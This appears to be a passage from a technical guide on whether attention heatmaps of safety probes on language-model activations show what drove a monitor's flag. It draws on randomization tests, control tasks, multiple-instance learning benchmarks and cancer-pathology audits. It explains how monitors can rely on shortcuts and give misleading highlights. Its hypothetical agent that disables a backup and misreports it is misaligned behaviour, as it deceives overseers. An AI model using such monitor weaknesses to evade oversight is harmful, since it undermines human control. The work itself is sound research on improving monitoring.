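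A difference in highlights between probes trained on true labels and probes trained on shuffled labels is only meaningful compared with a baseline, because two probes trained on the true labels with different random seeds may also disagree. Wiegreffe and Pinter's text classifiers did so on discharge notes without diabetes. The engineer should check whether probes with true labels agree with each other more than they agree with probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* comes with three seeds, so part of this baseline already exists.

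A probe can also fit shuffled labels without learning a useful query. If the training set has fewer conversations than an activation has entries, the value vector can usually fit every label even when all tokens have equal weight. A query that started at zero might then hardly change during training, and its flat heatmap would differ from the monitor's simply because the query had learned so little.

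In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a language model represents grammar, or whether the probe has learned the task by itself. Their control task gives each word a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

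| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorized a lot. High accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust a monitor's highlights unless the engineer also knows how well a monitor of the same design fits meaningless labels.

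Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unnaturally easy to memorize. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The outcome depends on how researchers build the control, much as the results of the image tests depended on the dataset.

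A more careful control than an ordinary shuffle can expose a suspected shortcut. The exclamation-mark monitor learned the style of the agent that misbehaved most often in its training data. An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between exclamation marks and labels, so the highlight on "Done!" disappears from the retrained probe and the monitor passes despite having learned the shortcut.

Suppose the engineer instead shuffles labels only among transcripts from the same agent. Each agent keeps its share of "misbehaving" labels, so exclamation marks still help predict the label, but the labels no longer depend on which of the agent's transcripts contain misbehaviour. If the retrained probe still highlights "Done!", the agent's style is enough to explain the highlight.

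*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other signal. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. This kind of control can only test for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

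### What a pass or a failure is worth

The exclamation-mark monitor would probably pass all the other tests. Training led its query to highlight exclamation marks, so a random query would usually highlight something else, and an ordinary shuffle removes the pattern that led it to do so. But passing shows only that the highlight on "Done!" depends on what the monitor learned, and this monitor learned the wrong thing. Passing also doesn't show that the score would fall without the highlighted words; testing that requires deleting them.

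Failing a randomization test is more informative than passing one. If the same tokens turn red when the query is random or the labels are meaningless, the colour is not evidence that the monitor detected anything there. The highlight could still be in the right place by luck. If an otherwise dull conversation contains one strange passage about nerve agents, almost any probe might highlight that passage, just as the digit was highlighted in an image with nothing else in it. An analyst who read the red words would then find the harm, but could not conclude that the monitor had detected it.

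## How often do attention weights find the right items when the answer is known?

Real conversations rarely come with marks on the tokens a monitor should highlight, so researchers build bags in which they know which items determine each label. They hide this information from the model during training, then compare its attention weights with those items.

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) reports a large test of this kind. Each bag held 250 items, which were either random vectors of four numbers, images of handwritten digits, or measurements of 27 proteins in single cells from breast tumours. The models used the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues and were trained with only the bag labels.

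### Three labelling rules

Haab and colleagues labelled the bags by three different rules. The last column of the table gives a monitoring case with the same logic.

| A bag is positive if it contains | Digit version | Monitoring case |
|---|---|---|
| at least one relevant item | a 3 | one forbidden instruction |
| both of two kinds | a 3 and a 9 | a dangerous request and a compliant answer |
| exactly one of two kinds | a 3 or a 9, but not both | an agent switches off a backup without reporting it, or reports doing so when it didn't |

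For each rule and type of data, they picked the five configurations (network sizes and training settings) with the best accuracy on validation data. An engineer without item labels would have to choose the same way. They then trained each configuration 100 times from different random seeds, producing 4,500 models in all.

They scored the weights by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random relevant item gets more weight than a random irrelevant one in the same set of positive bags. Under the second and third rules, both kinds count as relevant. They called a configuration bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65, a fairly generous standard.

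| Rule | Vectors | Digits | Cells | Bad configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 2 of 15 |
| Both kinds | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 10 of 15 |
| Exactly one | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 10 of 15 |

The weights usually contain information about which items matter. Averaged over the three types of data, about 4% of single models failed the 0.65 standard under the first rule, 31% under the second and 21% under the third. In the failed models that Haab and colleagues plotted, most items got nearly equal weight, and the few that stood out were not necessarily relevant.

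The second rule poses an extra problem for a simple attention probe because the probe's score is just a weighted average of token values, whereas the models in this experiment could process the pooled vector with further network layers. Suppose the dangerous request and the compliant answer each have a value of 4 and all other tokens have 0. If the probe puts all its weight on relevant tokens, as an ideal heatmap would, the score is 4 whether the text contains only the request, only the answer or both.

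The probe can score a request and answer together higher than either alone only if it leaves some weight on irrelevant tokens. Suppose exp(q·hₜ) adds up to 1 for the request, 1 for the answer and 2 for everything else, and the first two have a value of 4 and the rest 0. Then either one alone scores 4/3 and the pair scores 8/4 = 2. No choice of weights works for the exactly-one rule, because if each alone lifts the score over the threshold, so does the pair. The language model can remove both limitations, since the activations in the answer may already reflect what the user asked for. But then a heatmap that highlights only the answer could be faithful to the probe and still leave out the request, which is half of the problem.

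### Accuracy does not reveal the bad runs

With the random vectors and the at-least-one rule, every model from the top five configurations reached 100% validation accuracy. Yet in one configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 0.74 in AUROC, which measures how well their attention weights ranked relevant items above irrelevant ones. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the worst run scored at most 0.26. Its weights tended to rank relevant items below irrelevant ones, even though its validation accuracy was 100%.

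A model can classify every bag correctly even when its attention heatmap ranks every irrelevant item above every relevant one. Suppose half of the 250 items in a positive bag are relevant and have a value of 1, while all other items have a value of 0. If the model gives each irrelevant item four times the weight of a relevant one, it scores positive bags at 125/(125 + 500) = 0.2 and negative bags at 0. Any threshold between these scores separates the two classes perfectly.

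In seven of the nine tasks, Haab and colleagues found almost no correlation between a run's validation accuracy and the quality of its attention weights. In two of those seven, accuracy was always 100%, so no correlation could be measured. The other two tasks, the vectors under the second and third rules, had rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.65, but the most accurate runs of a single configuration could still differ in weight quality by 0.69 and 0.28. Discarding the less accurate models therefore helps a little on some tasks but doesn't remove the risk of poor weights.

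The heatmap may also depend on when training stops. *ASMIL* (2026), a paper on classifying pathology slides, reports that a slide's attention weights oscillate from one pass through the training data to the next instead of settling.

### Averaging 20 models

Haab and colleagues tried to improve the weights by averaging them over 20 models, which came either from different seeds of one configuration or from several configurations. The table gives the share of results that still failed the 0.65 standard.

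| Task | Single model | 20 from one configuration | 20 from several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, at least one | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Vectors, both kinds | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Vectors, exactly one | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, both kinds | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

On the other five tasks, either kind of averaging reduced the failures to zero. Averaging cancels errors that differ between runs but keeps errors that most runs share, which may be why the both-kinds rule stayed difficult. Averaging within one configuration also failed badly for some configurations, and an engineer without item labels can't tell which ones. Haab and colleagues suspect that a majority vote would do better where the models disagree, but they didn't test it.

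Using 20 probes is practical for monitors because training them on stored activations takes little compute. But the engineer should average the probes' contributions rather than their weights. If the monitor's score is the mean of the 20 probe scores, the mean contributions add up to exactly that score, apart from the bias. The mean weights don't show how much each token added to the score, because each probe multiplies its weights by its own token values.

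Comparing the 20 heatmaps before averaging them is also useful, because strong disagreement among them is a warning sign that an engineer can see without item labels.

### Items that count against the label

A heatmap of weights doesn't show the sign of each token's value. In a flagged conversation, the assistant's "I can't help with that" could therefore be as red as the request, even though it is evidence against the verdict.

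*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) distinguishes between which items matter and what outcome each one supports. Attention weights can show only which items matter. The paper compares the weights with methods that rerun the trained model on altered bags. One method scores each item alone. Another, MILLI, removes many different groups of items and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction. The table gives results for the attention-pooling models on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and the top of the ranking counts most.

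| Dataset | Relevant items per bag | Attention weights | Each item alone | MILLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented photographs | 15% | 0.717 | 0.801 | 0.794 |
| Digits, four classes | 8% | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.917 |
| Colon tissue | 27% | 0.692 | 0.847 | 0.810 |

The colon images come from the same collection that Ilse and colleagues used when they called the heatmap reliable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, since the scores average over several classes and the attention weights rank the items the same way for every class. But the better methods are easy to apply to a probe. Scoring a token alone gives its token value plus the bias, and removing one token gives the drop from the deletion formula. Early and colleagues also average these two measures, and the average did slightly better than either alone on the photographs and the digits.

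*xMIL* (2024) tested attention weights on the same four-class digit task, in which a bag's class depends on whether it contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. An 8 supports the class "both" but counts against the class "only a 9". The attention model classified the bags perfectly, but its attention weights scored 0.53 on a measure of how well a ranking puts supporting items at the top and opposing items at the bottom. Random scores got 0.31 on this measure, and relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, got 0.91.

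For a linear attention probe, the paper's propagation rule scores each token by its contribution. The gap between 0.53 and 0.91 is therefore good evidence for displaying contributions instead of weights, at least when items can count for or against the prediction.

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) scored the supporting items separately on this task, which shows how much of the poor result is due to the opposing items. Plain attention scored 86.8 out of 100 on supporting items alone, but only 53.1 when opposing items counted too. On a harder task, where a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, it scored 76.9 and 61.5. Attention is decent at finding supporting evidence in these bags, and adding an attention module trained to find opposing evidence raised the combined scores to 89.7 and 84.6.

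Sometimes a model bases its verdict on the absence of an item. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) added an easily recognized but harmless marker to every negative training bag. The positive bags contained one to four items that determined the label. At test time, they moved the marker to the positive bags, which shouldn't affect a model that had learned to find the relevant items.

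The pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test because it had learned to treat a bag as positive when the marker was missing. A monitor could likewise learn to flag conversations without a standard greeting if all its harmless training transcripts contained one, and its heatmap would still highlight some of the tokens present. A network that takes the maximum of the item scores passed this test but failed another in which positive bags needed two kinds of items, which attention pooling passed perfectly.

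### Planted evidence in text

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative. They then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so only the articles could predict the label. An LSTM classifier with one attention layer was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. Yet they got 8.6% of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

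In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The first model they trained put all its attention on those articles, but this result was misleading. Over 11 training runs, the articles got an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

Models that must first select some words and then classify from those alone selected almost only articles in most settings, so the task itself didn't prevent attention from finding them. But the attention result probably overstates the problem for probes, because this LSTM, like those in the 2019 dispute, could learn to move the evidence from an article to its neighbours.

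Earlier results on single sentences were more encouraging. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018) trained classifiers on sentence labels and used their attention weights to label individual words for uncertainty, grammatical errors and sentiment. This worked better than the alternatives on all three tasks. But Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, found that existing methods of this kind did poorly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They attribute this to the many attention layers, which spread a sentence's information over many tokens.

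Attention weights are worse at finding the right items in longer texts. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) used film reviews in which people had marked the words that justify the rating. Two attention-based methods on Longformer, a transformer for long texts, classified whole reviews with an F1 of 93 to 95. At ranking the marked words in positive reviews, both scored 7.8 or 7.9 out of 100, while random scores got 8.5. A model that read each sentence separately, with a training objective that reached more of the tokens, got 26.8. Because the comparison is with people's marks, these results are evidence about localization rather than faithfulness.

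### When few items are relevant

Haab and colleagues made relevant items very common in their bags, drawing irrelevant items with a probability of only 0.5 under the first rule and 0.4 under the other two. They report that changing these proportions made little difference, except in extreme cases, such as when very few items were relevant. A long transcript has this very low proportion of relevant items when only a few of its tokens show misbehavior.

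The same AUROC is also much less useful there. At 0.8, a fifth of the irrelevant items outrank a relevant one on average. If 10 tokens in a 10,000-token transcript are misbehaviour, about 2,000 harmless tokens will have more weight than a typical misbehaving one, and an analyst who reads the 50 tokens with the most weight may well see none of the 10.

High accuracy should, however, be stronger evidence that the weights are right when relevant items are rarer than in this experiment. The backwards model in the earlier calculation classified perfectly because half of its items were relevant. With one relevant item in 250, the same weights would give a positive bag a score of 0.001, which slight noise in the values would hide. A model that attends to the wrong items should therefore lose accuracy when evidence is rare, unless a shortcut makes up for it. But rare evidence would also make it harder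 for the model to learn which items to attend to.

Attention weights can also be checked against a baseline that ignores the input. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect bleeding in 21,744 brain scans, each a bag of 20 to 60 slices. Attention pooling classified scans about as well as mean pooling (0.919 and 0.920 AUROC), and its weights picked out the slices labelled as bleeding with an AUROC of 0.736. The baseline, a bell curve centred on the middle slice, scored 0.850 because bleeding tends to occur near the middle.

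Harmful text may also tend to appear in certain places, such as the start of the assistant's reply. A monitor's highlights should at least match human marks better than a rule that always highlights those places. Otherwise, agreement with human marks may only mean that the monitor has learned where harm usually occurs.

The closest test of truly rare items comes from cell samples. A Pap smear can contain 10 to 20 malignant cells among 100,000 or more. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of abnormal cells from 0.05% to 9% and measured how well different methods found them. Methods trained on labels for whole samples got substantially worse when the share was 1% or below. A method that learned only what normal cells look like, and flagged whatever differed, held up better and sometimes beat methods trained on cell-level labels.

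Chatterjee and colleagues expect attention pooling to rely on spurious patterns at such low rates, but they didn't include it in their comparison. In the beer reviews, the informative articles made up about 4% of the words, about 40 times the share of misbehaving tokens in the 10,000-token transcript.

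## What did audits of attention heatmaps in cancer pathology find?

Researchers have tested attention pooling on real data most thoroughly in cancer pathology. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of small square patches. Each slide has a diagnosis, but its patches have no labels. On some slides, expert pathologists have outlined the tumours, so researchers can remove the tumour tissue and check whether the model's prediction changes.

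These models also resemble activation monitors. A pretrained image network, called the encoder, turns each patch into a vector. The encoder usually stays fixed while a small classifier with attention pooling learns from the slide labels. The encoder corresponds to the language model and the classifier to the probe. The text classifiers of 2019 are a looser match because their encoders were trained together with the attention layer.

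Many of the tests use CAMELYON16, a set of 399 lymph node slides. The task is to detect breast cancer metastases, which are tumours that have spread from the breast. The average slide has about 10,000 patches, each 128 micrometres wide. The average tumour area would fill about 750 patches and the smallest only half of one. The share of relevant patches therefore varies widely between slides, as the share of relevant tokens probably does between conversations.

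### Removing the tumour

Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, built HIPPO, a tool that adds patches to a slide or removes them and then reruns the classifier. They trained attention-pooling classifiers on six encoders, with five random seeds each, and audited the most accurate of the five. They picked it by its results on the test slides, so the accuracies below are slightly flattering. (The classifiers on the encoder UNI averaged 0.982 over the five seeds, not 1.000.)

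In their main test, they removed every patch that touched a tumour outline from the 49 test slides with cancer. A classifier that relies on tumour should then call all 49 negative. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the classifier's accuracy on cancer slides and its accuracy on healthy slides.

| Encoder | Balanced accuracy | Share of healthy slides called negative | Share of cancer slides called negative without their tumour |
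|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| Virchow2 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.92 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 0.950 | 0.86 |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.77 (large metastases only) |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 0.912 | 0.92 |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 0.925 | 0.88 |

The UNI classifier made no errors on the original slides, but after the tumours were removed from 49 of them, it still classified 13 (27%) as positive. Nine of those 13 were among the 22 slides that had contained large metastases, giving a specificity of 0.59 for that group. It classified all 80 healthy slides as negative, so a general tendency to raise false alarms can't explain these errors.

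The CTransPath classifier is much less accurate, but its output for cancer slides with the tumours removed was about the same as for healthy slides. RetCCL's 0.88 is less impressive than it looks because its classifier detected only 30 of the 49 cancers in the first place.

The UNI classifier seems to respond to the tissue around a tumour. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also removed a margin around each outline, the share of correct negatives rose from 0.73 to 0.80 with a margin of 128 micrometres and to 0.88 with one of about a millimetre. They then took a ring of tissue about a millimetre wide from around each tumour, without the tumour itself, and added it to each of the 80 healthy slides. Rings from 10 of the 49 cancer slides made the UNI classifier's average prediction positive, and rings from 5 did so for the Phikon classifier.

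Relying on the ring isn't necessarily an error, because a metastasis can change the tissue around it, so the ring may contain real evidence of cancer. But a pathologist who assumes that a positive verdict means the model found tumour cells would be wrong about these slides. Similarly, a monitor could react to a user's delighted thanks after a harmful answer and score perfectly on its test set if the thanks and the harm always appeared together there.

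### Adding tumour to healthy slides

Tumour was not always enough for a positive verdict. The UNI classifier detected one small metastasis on the full slide but missed it when all other tissue was removed, so the positive verdict had depended on the surrounding tissue. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also inserted the tumour from each cancer slide into each healthy slide. For small metastases, the classifiers detected between 40% (RetCCL) and 96% (UNI) of the combinations.

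Adding a single tumour patch to each of 80 healthy slides gave nearly the opposite ranking. The REMEDIS, Phikon and RetCCL classifiers detected the patch in every slide, while UNI missed it in 41%, CTransPath in 35% and Virchow2 in 30%. The paper treats UNI's misses as a warning about small metastases, but the evidence for this is weak because all 80 slides received the same patch from the same tumour. When the researchers instead added increasingly large random samples of tumour patches, UNI was the most sensitive and RetCCL the least.

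A worst-case search gave a more worrying result. The researchers added tumour patches one at a time, always choosing the one that produced the lowest prediction. On some slides, they could add up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, about 90 patches, before the prediction turned positive. These patches looked largely the same as others that were enough on their own to produce a positive prediction. So an expert's sense of which patches are obviously cancerous is a poor guide to which ones affect the model's prediction. The same could easily be true of sentences that look obviously harmful.

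### A highlighted tumour that the model ignored

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also built a shortcut on purpose. They added a blue square, like a mark from a pathologist's pen, to every healthy slide and trained a new classifier on UNI's vectors. It reached a balanced accuracy of 1.0. On a cancer slide, its attention heatmap strongly highlighted the tumour. But when they removed the tumours from all 49 cancer slides, the classifier still called every one positive. It had learned to call a slide positive if it had no blue square.

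This is the dangerous case from the backup example, where the highlight is in the right place but the verdict depends on something else. Raff and Holt's experiment with a harmless marker had already shown that attention pooling can learn to rely on something being absent. The blue square case shows that the heatmap can look ideal when this happens. A plausible reason is that the attention weights must still be assigned to some patches when a slide has no blue square, and tumour patches are unusual enough to attract them.

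Measuring each patch's effect on the prediction was more informative than attention. On six cancer slides, the largest effect of any one patch ranged from 0.004 to 0.029 for the shortcut classifier, compared with 0.008 to 0.874 for a classifier trained on ordinary slides. But on one slide the two classifiers' largest effects were almost equal, at 0.007 and 0.008, so an engineer looking only at that slide could have missed the shortcut. Removing the whole tumour at once was a clearer test than measuring single patches.

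### Removing the most highlighted patches

If a heatmap explains a model's prediction, removing the most highlighted patches should weaken that prediction. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested this on models that predict how long patients with breast cancer or melanoma will survive. They took the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk and removed the 1% of patches with the most attention. The predicted risk went up in 40% of the breast cancer slides (102 of 256) and 45% of the melanoma slides (30 of 67), so the highlighted tissue in those slides had been lowering it. In the quarter with the lowest predicted risk, the highlighted patches had been raising the predicted risk in only 8% of breast cancer slides and 10% of melanoma slides.

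The melanoma model ranked patients by survival barely better than guessing (0.557, where 0.5 is chance). That makes its heatmaps useless for learning about melanoma, but they should still be faithful, meaning that they show what the model used to make its predictions.

Another test used 38 brain tumour slides on which a classifier had missed a mutation in the IDH gene. Removing the 20% of patches with the most attention corrected 16% of the errors. HIPPO's search corrected 76% by removing the same number of patches. At each step, it tries removing each remaining patch in turn, then discards the one whose removal most raises the predicted probability of a mutation. The two sets of patches typically overlapped by 70%. On one slide they overlapped by 89%, yet removing the high-attention patches raised the probability from 0.24 to only 0.30, while removing the patches chosen by the search raised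 it to 0.93.

The comparison somewhat favors the search, because it chooses patches by the same effect that the test measures. A search allowed to discard any fifth of a slide could probably also turn many slides without the mutation positive, so 76% likely overstates how well it finds the causes of errors. The 16% is still a poor result for attention. An analyst asking why a monitor missed something should not expect the tokens with the most attention to be the reason.

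Attention heatmaps were more useful for suggesting causes of error that researchers could then test. On one cancer slide that the CTransPath classifier missed, the heatmap concentrated on fat tissue. Removing the fat corrected the verdict, and the attention moved to the tumour. The researchers then added the same fat to the other cancer slides, where it rarely caused errors. Depending on the classifier, it led to misses on between 1 of 46 (Phikon) and 5 of 30 (RetCCL) previously detected cancers.

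### Scoring a whole heatmap by removal

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) compared complete heatmaps in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two encoders and three kinds of classifier. Four datasets were for classification, two for predicting a number such as the activity of a gene, and four for predicting survival. One classifier used plain attention pooling. The other two, a transformer and a Mamba network, pass information between patches before the final step.

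To score a heatmap, researchers rank the patches by the importance it assigns them. They remove 1% of the patches at a time, starting with the most important, and record the model's output after each step. Then they repeat this starting with the least important. The score is the average output in the second run minus the average output in the first. A faithful heatmap gets a high score because the output falls quickly in the first run and stays high in the second. A random order gets about zero.

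They compared six methods. The last column shows what each reduces to for a linear attention probe with weights aₜ, values vₜ and bias b.

| Method | How it scores a patch | For a linear attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | takes the attention weight | aₜ |
| Squared gradient | measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the patch's vector, in either direction | aₜ² times a constant, if the weights stay fixed |
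| Gradient × input | multiplies that gradient by the vector itself | aₜvₜ, if the weights stay fixed |
| Integrated gradients | does the same with an average of gradients, taken while all vectors grow from zero to full size | an average of such scores as the weights go from equal to their trained values |
| Single | runs the model on a slide that contains only this patch | vₜ + b |
| Relevance propagation | passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer by how much each supplied | aₜvₜ |

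Single-patch scoring did best, with an average rank of 1.8 when the six methods were ranked alongside a random order. Relevance propagation followed at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. The other three methods, including attention, had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was almost always much less faithful than the top three, and statistical comparisons often put it in the same group as the random order.

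The earlier four-token example shows how this can happen. Its tokens are "Done" (weight 0.60, value 0.1), "off" (0.25, 2.0), "duplicates" (0.10, −1.0) and "backup" (0.05, 6.0), and the starting score is 0.76. The removal score below averages over the full text and the three shortened versions.

| Ranking by | Scores as the most important tokens go first | Scores as the least important go first | Removal score |
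|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.75, 1.33, 6.00 | 0.48, 0.66, 0.10 | −1.96 |
| Contribution | 0.35, −0.06, −1.00 | 0.96, 2.67, 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Value | 0.48, −0.06, −1.00 | 0.96, 2.67, 6.00 | 2.55 |

For a probe, single-patch scoring ranks patches by value. This has a built-in advantage, because removing the highest value from a weighted average can never raise the average, and removing the lowest can never lower it. Ranking by weight or contribution doesn't guarantee this.

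However, the removal score counts every step equally, including those where almost nothing is left. An analyst reading a handful of red tokens cares mostly about the first few removals. In the example, removing the token with the largest contribution lowers the score to 0.35, while removing the one with the highest value lowers it only to 0.48. A token with a high value but almost no weight would be a poor first token to show, so contributions may still make the better heatmap for a monitor.

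Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also checked some heatmaps against a direct measurement. They trained transformer models to predict a gene's total activity in a region of breast tissue, then compared the heatmaps with the gene's measured activity at each spot. For the gene FASN, single-patch scoring, relevance propagation and integrated gradients reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of four slides. Attention heatmaps had consistently lower correlations for both genes tested. Four slides is a very small sample, but the comparison gives evidence about localization, which the removal score doesn't measure.

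In one study, comparing faithful heatmaps across slides also exposed a possible shortcut that no single heatmap would have made clear. The model detects human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours. The researchers took the 10% of patches with the highest relevance on each positive slide, counted the types of cells in them and grouped the slides by the result. In one group, the relevant patches contained many immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV tumours often start there, so the model may have learned to recognize the tonsil instead of the infection.

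### Classification with plain attention pooling

The results most relevant to an attention probe come from classification with plain attention pooling, and they are more favourable to attention. For example, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found no significant difference between attention and integrated gradients for tumour detection on CAMELYON16.

The same group's 2024 paper, *xMIL*, reports figures for this combination on four tasks. It removed patches only in order from most to least important and averaged the model's output for the predicted class, so lower numbers are better.

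| Task | Random order | Attention | Integrated gradients | Single | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases (CAMELYON16) | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| HPV infection | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention did clearly better than a random order on three of the four tasks, and slightly better than integrated gradients at distinguishing types of lung cancer. The paper concludes that attention was faithful only in simple tumour detection. That seems a little harsh given the lung cancer result, but attention did worse than single-patch scoring and relevance propagation every time, and it was close to useless on the HPV task.

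The results also varied widely between slides. For attention on CAMELYON16, the mean was 0.65 and the standard deviation was 0.46. This may be partly because removing patches from a healthy slide rarely makes it look cancerous, so the output stays high whatever order they are removed in.

A heatmap of a probe's weights therefore probably contains some information about what drove the score, but less than a heatmap of its values or contributions would.

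### Weights have no sign

*xMIL* sets three requirements for a good heatmap. An item's score should be able to depend on the other items in the bag. Positive scores should mark evidence for the label, and negative scores should mark evidence against it. A larger score should mean a larger effect.

Attention weights are always positive, so they fail the requirement to separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. The paper measured the effect of this with bags of handwritten digits in which 4, 6 and 8 counted for the label and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. A bag was positive if it contained more distinct digits from the first set than from the second. Attention pooling classified the bags almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.97), but its weights scored only 0.45 on the ranking measure used in the four-class digit task described earlier, barely above the 0.42 for random scores. On the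 same measure, single-item scoring got 0.89, relevance propagation 0.91 and integrated gradients 0.93.

On one of the paper's slides, a transformer model had wrongly classified a tumour as HPV-negative. Relevance propagation showed evidence for the infection at the tumour's border, where a pathologist found a high density of immune cells, a known sign of HPV. It also showed a larger area of evidence against the infection inside the tumour. So the model had detected the right sign but given more weight to the evidence against infection, which the attention heatmap could not show.

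Single-patch scoring failed on that slide too. Every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own, although the model's output for the full slide was close to 0. The method violates the context requirement because a patch gets the same score whatever else is on the slide. This can make it fail in a transformer, where patches interact. Patches in plain attention pooling affect each other only by competing for weight, which helps explain why single-patch scoring did so well there.

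### Something lights up on a healthy slide

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DTFD-MIL*, trained a standard attention-pooling classifier on CAMELYON16 and drew its heatmaps. They report that healthy slides always had strong false highlights, though they judged this by eye and printed only five examples. The false highlights are unsurprising, because a slide's attention weights sum to one even when it has no tumour to highlight.

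The usual way of drawing the heatmap makes the problem worse. Like several groups before them, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights on each slide separately:

a′ₜ = (aₜ − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

Rescaling always gives the patch with the most weight a 1, the brightest colour, and the patch with the least a 0. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches, with weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011. The classifier weights them almost equally, but the heatmap still uses its full range of colours. The brightest patch is therefore just as bright on a healthy slide as on one with a large tumour.

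Zhang and colleagues propose a score that combines the weight with the gradient of the output for each class. For a linear classifier, it works out to the contribution, aₜvₜ, which they then convert into a probability that the patch is tumour. A patch that contributes nothing gets a probability of 0.5, and they leave such patches uncoloured. With this score, most of the false highlights on healthy slides disappeared. (They also redesigned the model itself, but these heatmaps came from the standard one.)

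Monitor heatmaps have the same two defects. An analyst who opens only flagged conversations sees every heatmap alongside an alarm, and can easily assume that the red words caused the alarm. Drawing the same heatmap for a few dozen harmless conversations would show how red ordinary text gets. The heatmaps should also use one fixed colour scale for all conversations, preferably for signed contributions, so that a harmless conversation can look harmless.

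### From patches to tokens

The arithmetic of pooling also applies to tokens, but the removal tests apply only partly. In these studies, the encoder processes each patch separately, so removing a patch removes all the information the classifier had about it. The classifier also ignores the order of the patches, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues confirmed that shuffling them left its outputs unchanged. A slide with some patches removed is therefore still a valid input, although it may not resemble any real tissue.

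An engineer can remove a token's activation from a probe's average just as easily, but because of context mixing, later activations may still contain information about that token. Suppose a monitor keeps flagging the backup conversation after the engineer drops the activations for "switched off the nightly backup". In pathology, the same result showed that the classifier was using other tissue. Here, the monitor could be relying on other words, or the activations at "because it kept restoring them" could still encode that the agent switched off the backup.

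Deleting the phrase from the text and running the language model again would remove that information too. If the flag then disappears, the phrase affected it even though the phrase's own activations did not. But the deletion also changes every later activation and may leave an odd sentence. Neither kind of removal is as clean as cutting a tumour out of a slide, and comparing the two is more informative than using either alone.

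EleutherAI's probe design includes a position bias, so when some tokens are removed, the rest must keep their original positions. The same applies to a probe that averages over sliding windows, because closing the gap would put tokens that were not close together into the same window.

Context mixing also helps, because a token's value, unlike the score of an isolated patch, already reflects what came before it. The word "polyester" can have a high value after a prompt that makes it a lie and a low one after a prompt that makes it true. Single-token scoring therefore avoids some of the blindness to context that *xMIL* found in single-patch scoring.

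Transplants would be harder in a language model. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues could put a tumour into 80 healthy slides and learn whether it was enough for a positive verdict. An activation copied from a harmful conversation into a harmless one would carry traces of its old context, and those traces might cause a positive verdict. The engineer would have to insert the words instead and rerun the language model, and even then the same words might be harmless in the new conversation.

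## Which words do safety monitors rely on?

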